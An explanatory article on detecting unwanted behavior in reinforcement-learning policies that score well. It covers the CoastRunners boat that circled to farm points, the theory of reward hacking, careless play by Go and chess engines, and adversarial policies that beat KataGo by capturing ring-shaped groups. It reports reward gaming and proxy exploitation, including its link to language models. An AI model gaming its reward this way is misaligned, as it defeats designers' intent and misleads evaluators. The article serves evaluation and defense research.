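# Finding unwanted behaviors in policies that already score well on their objective

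## Why a high score can hide unwanted behavior

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Engineers use reinforcement learning to build game players, controllers for robots and computer networks, and language models that carry out tasks. They usually judge the result by a single score, such as the share of games won or tasks completed. That score shows what the program achieved but very little about how, so a program can rank near the top and still waste effort, cheat or mislead people. Researchers have developed several methods for finding such behavior when the score doesn't reveal it.

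OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that points would track racing well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

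Anyone who saw only the benchmark score would have counted this as a success. People found the fault by watching the boat. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled the screen recording and Amodei's reaction on finding the behavior: "It explains the safety problem." Clark now sees no difference between that boat and a language model that optimizes a confusing reward correlated with being helpful. He drew this analogy in a speech, and claims about language models still need evidence from language models. But anyone who watches the boat can grasp the basic problem in seconds.

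### Policies, trajectories and metrics

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. Zhao's thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard formal definition of a policy as a mapping from each state of the environment to the probability of each possible action. The rule is usually a trained neural network. A language model working on a task is also a policy, and its actions are the text it writes and the commands it issues. A trajectory, which engineers also call a log or transcript, is the full record of what the agent observed, did and (for a language model) wrote during one run.

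The success metric is the number people use to rank policies, such as win rate, success rate, or share of tests passed. The proxy objective is the measurable reward a policy trains on, which stands in for what the designers want. When one number serves as both, as the game's points did in the boat race, a policy that exploits the proxy also rises in the ranking, and there is no second number to check the score against.

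Dithering is repeated back-and-forth, hesitation or aimless action that does not advance the task. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which proposes grading robot runs on more than their outcome, measures three forms of it separately: detours, backtracking and stagnation. Policies still differed on such measures even among runs in which the robot successfully handed over a microphone. Dithering is mild compared with cheating, but it is a useful example because the agent really does reach the goal. Deciding what counts as dithering takes some judgment, because a robot that stops to let its arm settle, or a research agent that checks a fact twice, may be advancing the task.

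### The objective is indifferent

If a task pays a reward of 1 on success and nothing otherwise, every successful run has the same return, which is the sum of its rewards. An agent that walks straight to its goal in 10 steps earns 1, and so does an agent that wanders and arrives after 50. Zhao uses a navigation task of this kind to show that such an agent has no incentive to hurry, though it has no incentive to wander either. Many policies therefore get the top score, and which of them training produces depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Similarly, when Go and chess engines train only to win, their margin of victory doesn't affect the reward.

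The usual remedy is discounting. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ for every step that passes before it arrives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the case where the only reward comes at the end. A success at step T has a return of γ^T, and a failure has a return of 0. With γ = 0.99, the 10-step success has a return of 0.99^10, or about 0.90, and the 50-step success has a return of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the two no longer tie.

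The problem returns if every run has the same length. Some environments run to a fixed final step and give the reward there, no matter when the agent achieved its goal. Every success is then discounted by the same amount, and the same paper proves that discounting doesn't change which strategies are best in this case.

| Agent reaches its goal after | No discount | Discount 0.99, run ends at the goal | Discount 0.99, run always lasts 50 steps |
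|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 50 steps | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Even where discounting works, it can favor speed over reliability. A hasty policy that succeeds in 10 steps, but only 80 percent of the time, has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.90, or about 0.72. A careful policy that always succeeds but takes 50 steps gets only 0.61. If the designer wanted success, the policy with the higher score is the worse one. Designers also do not always choose γ with speed in mind. Zhao notes that lower values tend to make neural network training more stable, and that researchers use them for this reason even on tasks whose real objective includes no discount.

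Discounting also works for language models. *IterResearch* (2025) trains a research agent, which searches for information over many rounds, with a discount of 0.995 per step. It compares two runs that both reach the correct answer, one in 5 steps and the other in 20. Because of the 15 extra steps, each early step of the longer run earns 0.995^15, or about 93 percent, of what the same step earns in the shorter one. Each repeated search therefore lowers the reward for earlier steps, though by only half a percent. The discount applies during training, so if people later rank the agents by their share of correct answers, a 5-step answer and a 20-step answer count the same.

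Discounting over time also doesn't penalize faults that take no extra time. If two robots finish in the same number of steps but one moves smoothly and the other shakes, they get the same return unless the reward has a term for shaking.

Near-ties in score can hide unwanted behavior much as exact ties do. Aurora is a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data into a network, and its reward favors high throughput and penalizes delay and lost packets. Aurora is generally very successful, but *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) examines a fault that sometimes makes it slow down on a nearly perfect network, with very low delay and almost no lost packets. Slowing down reduces throughput and therefore the reward, but a few bad steps barely change a total summed over a long run.

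Carmel and Katz's remedy supports this interpretation. They labeled situation-action pairs as desirable or undesirable and fitted a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the network readings) to the labels. They then retrained the controller, reducing its reward whenever the tree flagged an action. They did the same for a traffic-light controller and for the game Snake. Undesirable actions became much rarer in all three systems, while performance held steady or improved in two and fell slightly in the third. If engineers can remove a behavior with almost no loss of reward, then the original reward depended very little on that behavior.

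### The proxy objective pays for the behavior

In the boat example, the agent earned its score by circling, which is worse than the score merely failing to register the behavior. More training of the same sort would only have made the agent better at circling. A reward that favored creature words in ChatGPT's responses worked the same way.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a reward that an agent collects on the way to a goal so that it does not have to learn from the final outcome alone. Such rewards can change which policy is best, and here the best policy became going in circles. A known way to avoid this is to make the shaping reward "potential-based". The designer gives every state a number, its potential, and rewards the agent by the change in potential from one state to the next. An agent that completes a loop returns to the potential where it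 began, so its shaping rewards for the loop sum to zero (ignoring discounting). In CoastRunners the targets reappeared, so the agent could collect full points on every lap.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves a limit on what careful reward design can achieve. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever happens, or in the trivial case where both rank all policies identically. Roughly, this is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and if two such sums have different weights, some change in behavior will normally raise one and lower the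 other.

This result shows that a harmful way of raising the proxy exists somewhere among all policies, but not whether training will find it. If the choice is limited to deterministic policies, or to any finite set of stochastic ones, the paper shows that useful unhackable pairs always exist. Still, designers probably shouldn't expect to write down a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimization.

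In 2016, OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, almost all of whom try to finish the course, or having a person rate the quality of its runs. OpenAI guessed that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. That seems right for a boat that is visibly on fire, but less clearly right for behavior that the rater cannot see or happens to like.

### The behavior is rare, or absent from the tests

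A policy may also behave well in every test and badly later, partly because tests sample only some of its possible runs. If a policy misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest p compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence. For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

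The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered it, for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* calculates that an event not seen in 100 patients may still have a rate of up to 3 percent, and one not seen in 1,000 a rate of up to 0.3 percent.

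A policy that misbehaves on 0.3 percent of requests would misbehave 3,000 times a day if it handled a million requests a day. A tester would need three million clean runs to bring the upper limit on the misbehavior rate down to one in a million.

Even these figures assume that the tester recognizes the behavior whenever it occurs. If a check flags only half of the real problems (a recall of 50 percent), 1,000 runs without a flag are still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent, twice the limit for a check that catches every problem. If the check flags none of them, the runs provide no evidence about the rate. This was roughly the case for the boat while its score was the only check.

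The rule also requires the test runs to come from the same conditions as later use. If a warehouse robot completes 1,000 clean runs on dry floors, those runs give no bound for wet floors, and another 100,000 dry runs would not help. Opponents and malicious users make the problem worse because they look for situations where the policy goes wrong.

### Four ways of looking past the score

Trajectory inspection means reading or watching individual runs to see how the agent reached its result. It requires a reader who has the time and knows the task well enough to notice problems. The reader can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that labels or scores trajectories.

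Behavior mining finds recurring patterns in many trajectories by counting, matching sequences or clustering similar runs. For instance, an analyst might count how often a coding agent reopens a file it has just closed. The method needs many logs in a consistent format, and someone still has to decide which patterns matter.

Anomaly detection flags runs or policies that differ from a reference. The reference must be something people have good reason to regard as normal, such as a trusted older policy or a record of how humans do the task. Anomaly detection won't flag a fault that the reference shares.

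Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs, opponents or conditions that make a policy behave badly. It requires a test for what counts as bad and a way to search, either a person with ideas to try or an algorithm that can run the policy thousands of times. A successful search shows that the behavior is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

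## Go and chess engines that win with careless moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. AlphaGo and many programs modeled on it chose moves to maximize their chance of winning, whatever the margin, and often gave points away once they were safely ahead. Chess programs with the same aim took needlessly long routes to checkmate, and neither habit can be detected from a program's win rate.

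### What commentators noticed in AlphaGo's games

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Commentators on the second game found it strange that AlphaGo played seemingly bad moves that gave up points. Irpan (2016), in *AlphaGo LSD*, explained that a game engine maximizes its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top human player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis gave the same explanation at the press conference, adding that AlphaGo takes the less risky path.

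Giving up a few points to close off a dangerous fight is good play, and strong humans do it too. But a post in the Go forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016) objected that many of AlphaGo's point-losing moves looked silly rather than safe, particularly in the endgame. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) cites moves 210 and 214 of a game in a published book of commentary as examples, and reports the same pattern in many of the book's other games that did not end in resignation.

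Commentators needed the engine's estimates as well as its moves, because they could not always tell a careless move from a real mistake by watching the board. In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that killed a group of its own stones. The professional commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou in *Challenge Match* calls the choice foolish from a human point of view. But when Fan Hui checked AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances, it had barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70 percent, and AlphaGo went on to win. The game was still open at move 58, so AlphaGo was not yet coasting.

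Those estimates can be wrong. In *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (American Go Association E-Journal, December 2017), the professional Go player Michael Redmond reviewed a game between two later versions of AlphaGo. He remarked that Master had begun to play as it did when finishing won games against humans, and he suspected that it had misread a sequence about 60 moves long.

### Why winning moves end in a tie

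AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero (which also plays chess) and many of their open-source imitators share a design that ignores the size of a win. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then follows promising moves several turns ahead, averages the estimates for the positions it reaches, and typically plays the move it has explored most.

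Morandin and colleagues describe the consequence with an S-shaped curve. If a player expects to finish L points ahead, the chance of winning is roughly

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βL))

where β measures how settled the game is. Take β = 1. A move that turns a half-point lead into a half-point deficit cuts the chance of winning from 62 to 38 percent, which any search will notice. A move that cuts a lead from 10.5 points to 9.5 lowers it from 99.997 to 99.993 percent. It throws away exactly as many points, but the difference is far smaller than the errors in the network's estimates, so the search chooses between the two moves more or less by accident.

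Engines can also take longer to win than they need to. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows an example from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero, playing Black, could have won at once but chose a move that let it win a turn later. It had valued every available move above 0.99. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which studied chess variants, contains an AlphaZero game in which White passed over a strong and tempting rook check for a slower approach. The annotation includes the remark "a win is a win!" Discounting later wins would break the tie between faster and slower wins, but it would do little for Go, where giving away a point need not make the game any longer.

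### The SAI experiment

Go players already believed that AlphaGo played carelessly when ahead, but they had not measured this. Morandin and colleagues did so in July 2019. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so they used Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the same design, and compared it with SAI, their own modification of Leela Zero.

SAI's network estimates the whole curve instead of a single chance of winning, so it can predict its chances if it had to give its opponent extra points. To train it, the team sometimes restarted practice games from lopsided positions, with the komi changed to make them even. During play, SAI can average its winning chances over a range of imaginary handicaps, from none up to the one that would make the current position even. Part of that range lies on the steep section of the curve, where losing a point clearly lowers the chance of winning.

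Both engines played 200 games as White on a 9×9 board instead of the standard 19×19. Their opponent was W3, a weaker SAI network that plays between strong amateur and professional level. Leela Zero won all 200 games and SAI won 194. The team drew 20 games at random from each engine's wins, shuffled them, and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, separately estimated the final score of each game and judged whether the winner had played any suboptimal move.

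The two assessors found no suboptimal move in 18 of SAI's 20 wins, against 11 of Leela Zero's 20 (p = 0.013). They estimated that SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. Their estimates differed by 1.53 points on average. The difference was 0.8 points in the 32 games where both called their own estimate reliable, and 4.3 in the other eight. Using only the reliable games barely changed the average margins, to 15.0 and 6.0. The paper doesn't report how often the assessors agreed about suboptimal moves, although the main result depends on that judgment. Because 40 games is a small sample, Fisher's exact test is also more suitable than the chi-squared test the team used. It gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the same counts, which is still evidence in SAI's favor, but weaker.

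SAI and Leela Zero also use different networks, so the difference might not come from the way SAI values points. A larger set of games in the same paper helps here because the networks stay fixed while the settings change. Three strong SAI networks played as White, and the table gives their average results for each setting.

| How SAI values a position | Wins against an equal opponent | Average winning margin | Wins against W3 | Average winning margin |
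|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning only | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Averaged over handicaps | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| Averaged, but only when the estimated chance of winning exceeds 70% | 64.3% | 15.3 | 95.8% | 21.3 |
| Always as if the game were even | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Switching from the first setting to the second more than doubled the margin against W3 and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point, so SAI could have won by more all along. Against an equal opponent, the same switch lost many more games. Waiting to switch until SAI was well ahead avoided some of those losses, but the three networks varied so much in these games that small differences mean little.

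### Why not just maximize the score?

An engine that maximized its average score would never give away a point for nothing, but it would risk losing games it could win for certain. Suppose it can either win by 10.5 points for certain or gamble on a move that wins by 20.5 points if it works and loses by half a point if it fails. The gamble has the higher average score as long as the chance of failure is below about 48 percent. An engine that maximized its chance of winning would refuse the gamble, however small the chance of failure. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) explained that they did not use the score as the reward because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

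Several of the same researchers later trained such an engine in *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022), changing Leela Zero's training target from the result to the final score, again on a 9×9 board. The engine learned to play sensibly, but it stopped improving early and remained weaker than SAI. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, despite being clearly ahead in several of them. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to enlarge its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. This was one training run on a small board, but the failure was consistent with the argument above.

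KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, adds a limited reward for points to the reward for winning. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced the term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for playing with handicaps. If x is the final margin, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and KataGo adds

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where b is the width of the board. The constant c sets how much points matter. Wu started it at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. The calculation then goes as follows:

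1. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts for the current position. The curve is steepest there, so points near the expected result count most.
2. For each position the search reaches, the network predicts an average final margin and how uncertain it is. KataGo averages the score term over that range of outcomes.
3. It adds the result to the expected value of winning or losing, and the search maximizes the sum.

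In the earlier example, a lead falls from 10.5 points to 9.5 on a full-size board. With c = 0.4, this lowers the score term by about 0.013 and the win term by only about 0.0001, so the score term makes the lost point count more than a hundred times as much in the search. The arctangent also flattens out for large gains, so the score term can never exceed 0.4, while turning a win into a loss lowers the win term by 2. Under KataGo's formula, the gamble above is worth taking if its risk of failure is at most about 5 percent, compared with 48 percent for an engine that maximizes score. KataGo therefore makes fewer careless moves in return for taking slightly more risk to gain points.

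KataGo's network also learns to predict the final margin and which player will own each point on the board, which is different from being rewarded for the score. These predictions helped it learn to win. In shorter test runs, training without them took about 1.65 times as long to reach a given strength. The extra targets show where on the board a game was lost, information that the result alone doesn't give.

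Chess has no score to add, so developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero, used game length instead. They gave its network a "moves left" head, an additional output that predicts how many more moves the game will last. The search can use this prediction to break ties, favoring the shortest predicted game when several moves all appear to win and the longest when the position is lost. Because the prediction can be wrong, this makes slow wins less likely but doesn't guarantee the fastest win.

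### Comparison with perfect play

Human assessors can miss things, but some endgames have exact solutions. In chess, tablebases list the result of every position with up to seven pieces, along with the best moves. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece position where the choice of move could change the result. They used an early, weak network and a strong one. Each network played both without search and with a search of 400 simulations per move. In the three-piece endings the strong network with search made no mistakes at all. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, gives these totals:

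| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

More search generally reduced errors further. In winning positions where each side has a king and a pawn, the error rate fell from 0.0102 percent at 400 simulations to 0.0015 percent at 1,600. In one exception, the strong network on its own slightly favored the winning move, but the search initially overvalued a drawing move and chose it unless given more than 2,000 simulations.

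These figures provide almost no information about careless wins, because Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. An engine that shuffled its pieces for 40 moves before giving checkmate would have a perfect record. They left careless wins for future work, along with the question of how often such delays would run into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

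*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the Go engine KataGo on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. The hardest were 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a correct move in 58.2 percent of these without search and 73.6 percent with a small search of 100 visits, where a visit is one look at a position. When Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits, the network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer, because it rated the losing moves about as highly as the winning ones.

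Husna and Müller also compared two standards of correctness. The weaker one accepts any move that keeps the best result available against perfect play. The stronger one requires the move that improves the position most, in positions where the solver can identify such a move. In 345 easier positions, the strong network with a small search met the weaker standard every time but the stronger one only 73.8 percent of the time. They suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and has not learned the small differences between moves. So the careless play seems to persist in a milder form, even with the score term.

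Using 500 visits per move, KataGo won 90.8 percent of full games against the solver from a set of winning endgames. In many of these endgames a single mistake loses the game, so the result is not as poor as it would be from ordinary winning positions.

### Is it a flaw?

A move that gives away three points but leaves the chance of winning unchanged does no harm under the rules of the game. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), a forum thread with posts by OliverBr, MikeGL and others, discusses Leela's habit of "trolling" won endgames. The user MOBMAT asked who would care, in a tournament with little time to think, whether a win took 10 moves or 30. Another user, carldaman, replied that a quick win is more efficient.

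MOBMAT's point about tournaments holds as long as the engine's estimate is right. In the 2016 Go thread, Bill Spight pointed out that a smaller lead leaves less room for a later error. Another player, mitsun, answered that the engine already takes such risks into account. Spight replied that the engine's estimate of the risk also has errors. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports that slack moves can occasionally erode an advantage enough to change the result.

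The estimate may also be wrong for the actual opponent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of what chess players can learn from AlphaZero, includes a position where AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. According to the commentary, other moves carried no risk and would have kept winning chances if White made a mistake. AlphaZero valued all the drawing moves equally because its evaluation does not rely on the opponent making mistakes, but against a human, forcing the draw gives up chances of winning.

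Careless play is easier to call a flaw when people use the engine for something other than winning. A student who copies a careless endgame learns bad technique. In handicap games the engine starts far behind, and the curve is as flat there as it is when the engine is far ahead, so its moves tie again and it plays badly. SAI's adjustment helped in one extreme case, with two extra black stones on the board and komi of 6.5. Two of the three strong networks had won less than 5 percent of these games against W3, and with the adjustment they won 12.0 and 22.5 percent. The third did not improve, and the effect was inconsistent under other handicaps.

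Careless play also makes the final margin a poor guide to how well the loser played. In May 2019 SAI, set to maximize only its chance of winning, beat Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, by 2.5 points. SAI was stronger than that margin suggested, since it then won games in which it gave him 2, 4 and finally 6 extra points, though it lost its first attempt at 6.

AlphaGo is no longer current, and neither is Leela Zero, whose training ended in February 2021. Husna and Müller describe KataGo as the strongest open-source Go program and a study tool for amateurs and professionals. It evaluates moves by points as well as wins, but in a close endgame its preferred move may still be only one of several that win.

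## How a trained opponent exposed a weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go engines make careless moves that lose points but seldom lose games. A superhuman engine might also have a weakness that loses games outright, and a high win rate against ordinary opponents can't rule that out. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such a weakness in KataGo by training another program to beat it. This kind of program, which they call an adversarial policy, learns to make one particular opponent play badly and may be very weak against anyone else. Their strongest adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but it lost to a team member who was a novice at Go.

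### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so both players improved together. Wang and colleagues trained only the adversary and kept KataGo fixed. The adversary had "gray-box" access: it could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

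The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo. The team therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

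The adversary searched with 600 visits per move. On its own turns in the search, it explored promising moves in the usual way. On KataGo's turns, it used a likely move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. This prediction ignored KataGo's own search, so it took little compute but was less accurate when KataGo searched far ahead.

Training the strongest adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100), which is 14 percent of the at least 15,881 GPU-days used to train KataGo's network. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computing, already won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The comparison matters because training a better Go player for longer could also beat KataGo without revealing any particular flaw.

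### The passing attack and the scoring rules

The first adversary the team trained used a trick that many Go players did not think exposed a real weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones could not avoid capture and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games skip that step and treat every stone as alive, so an area containing stones of both colors belongs to neither player.

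The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

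Critics objected that a sensible human would also have passed when KataGo did, and that KataGo lost only because the scoring method was unusual. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo had trained on variants of the computer rules, received the rules as an input, and lost under the rules it was configured to use.

The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing. On its own, though, this would have been a fairly minor finding, because a human referee would still have awarded KataGo most of these games, and the attack stopped working once KataGo searched with at least 32 visits per move.

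The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. (The patch also created a weakness, because it forced KataGo to move in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones.) When the team repeated the whole training process against the patched program, they got a second adversary with a much more serious attack. This attack captures KataGo's stones on the board, so it doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

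### Capturing a ring of stones

In Go, stones of the same color that touch along the lines form a group. A group survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, and the opponent captures all of it by filling the last one. The second adversary exploits groups that form a closed ring, which Go researchers call cyclic groups:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost.
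2. KataGo surrounds these stones, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, so that the ring has enemy stones on both sides.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere while it could still save the ring. The adversary fills the remaining empty points and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

In one game that the team's Go expert annotated, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary set up its bait at move 20 and began to encircle the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that the expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found.

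KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of such a game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Commentators had used AlphaGo's estimates to tell careless moves from real mistakes, but in these games KataGo's estimates were wrong as well as its moves.

More search helped KataGo, though not enough. These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch:

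| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between 82 and 72 percent could be chance, but the decline from 97.3 percent is real. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits. Each position was the last point where KataGo could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

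The adversary won despite being weak at Go in general. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked at about the level of a novice. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a rating that places all players on a single scale of strength does not reveal KataGo's weakness.

### A flaw shared by separately trained programs

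Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each set to 100,000 search visits per move, a level at which they normally beat even top professionals. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He then beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

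These wins show that the attack is a general strategy that a person can understand, rather than a sequence of moves that confuses one network. Leela Zero's developers trained it separately from KataGo, so the flaw can't be an accident of KataGo's training run. Without further training, the adversary itself won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Those rates are low, but the adversary plays at a novice level and should win none of these games, and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt.

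The cause is more likely to be something the programs share than a peculiarity of one of them. Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when it has come full circle. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they broke the ring by changing the color of a single stone, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the score, the best moves and the safety of every group stayed almost the same.

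Wu's explanation centered on the convolutional network, which all these programs use and which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by training a Go program with a transformer, the design behind large language models, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary still beat it in 2.5 percent of games, and a version of the adversary retrained against the new program won 78 percent. The flaw can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself may rarely build rings and so have little chance to learn to judge them.

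### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo with 0.08 percent of its practice games starting from positions with rings under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9 percent of games against the new network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The extra training lowered its win rate against the old KataGo from 97.3 to 55.8 percent, so it had moved to a somewhat different version of the attack.

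Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later KataGo networks. They also tried a more systematic defense, in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. Together with the transformer, this gives three defenses. They attacked each with an adversary trained for the purpose, while the defending program searched 65,536 visits per move:

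| Defense | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% |

The first two defenses probably helped somewhat, since the undefended KataGo lost 82 percent of games even with about 15 times as much search. All three winning adversaries still captured rings. They differed in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it.

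One new adversary exploited a different flaw by setting up positions where KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this research, a KataGo developer noted that the repetition rule almost never changes which move is best. The network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule.

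The same developer argued that each adversary stops exploring once it finds one or two ways to win, leaving many others undiscovered. That would explain why defenses work so well against known attacks but still fail against new ones. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so methods that find attacks with less computing might make this kind of defense more practical.

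Changing the network's architecture may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional layers with a transformer and significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70.44 percent. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. In 2026 KataGo released a transformer-based network. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, its analysis is significantly stronger and it misreads complicated fights less often. But greater strength in ordinary positions is not evidence of resistance to this attack, since the original KataGo was already superhuman when it lost.

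### How often ordinary games meet the flaw

The 97.3 percent win rate applies to an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, so it doesn't measure how often KataGo would misjudge a ring against someone simply trying to play well. Wang and colleagues describe such rings as very uncommon in normal play, and they knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. Measuring the error rate in normal play would require collecting a large sample of normal games, finding the rings, and checking how KataGo handled each one.

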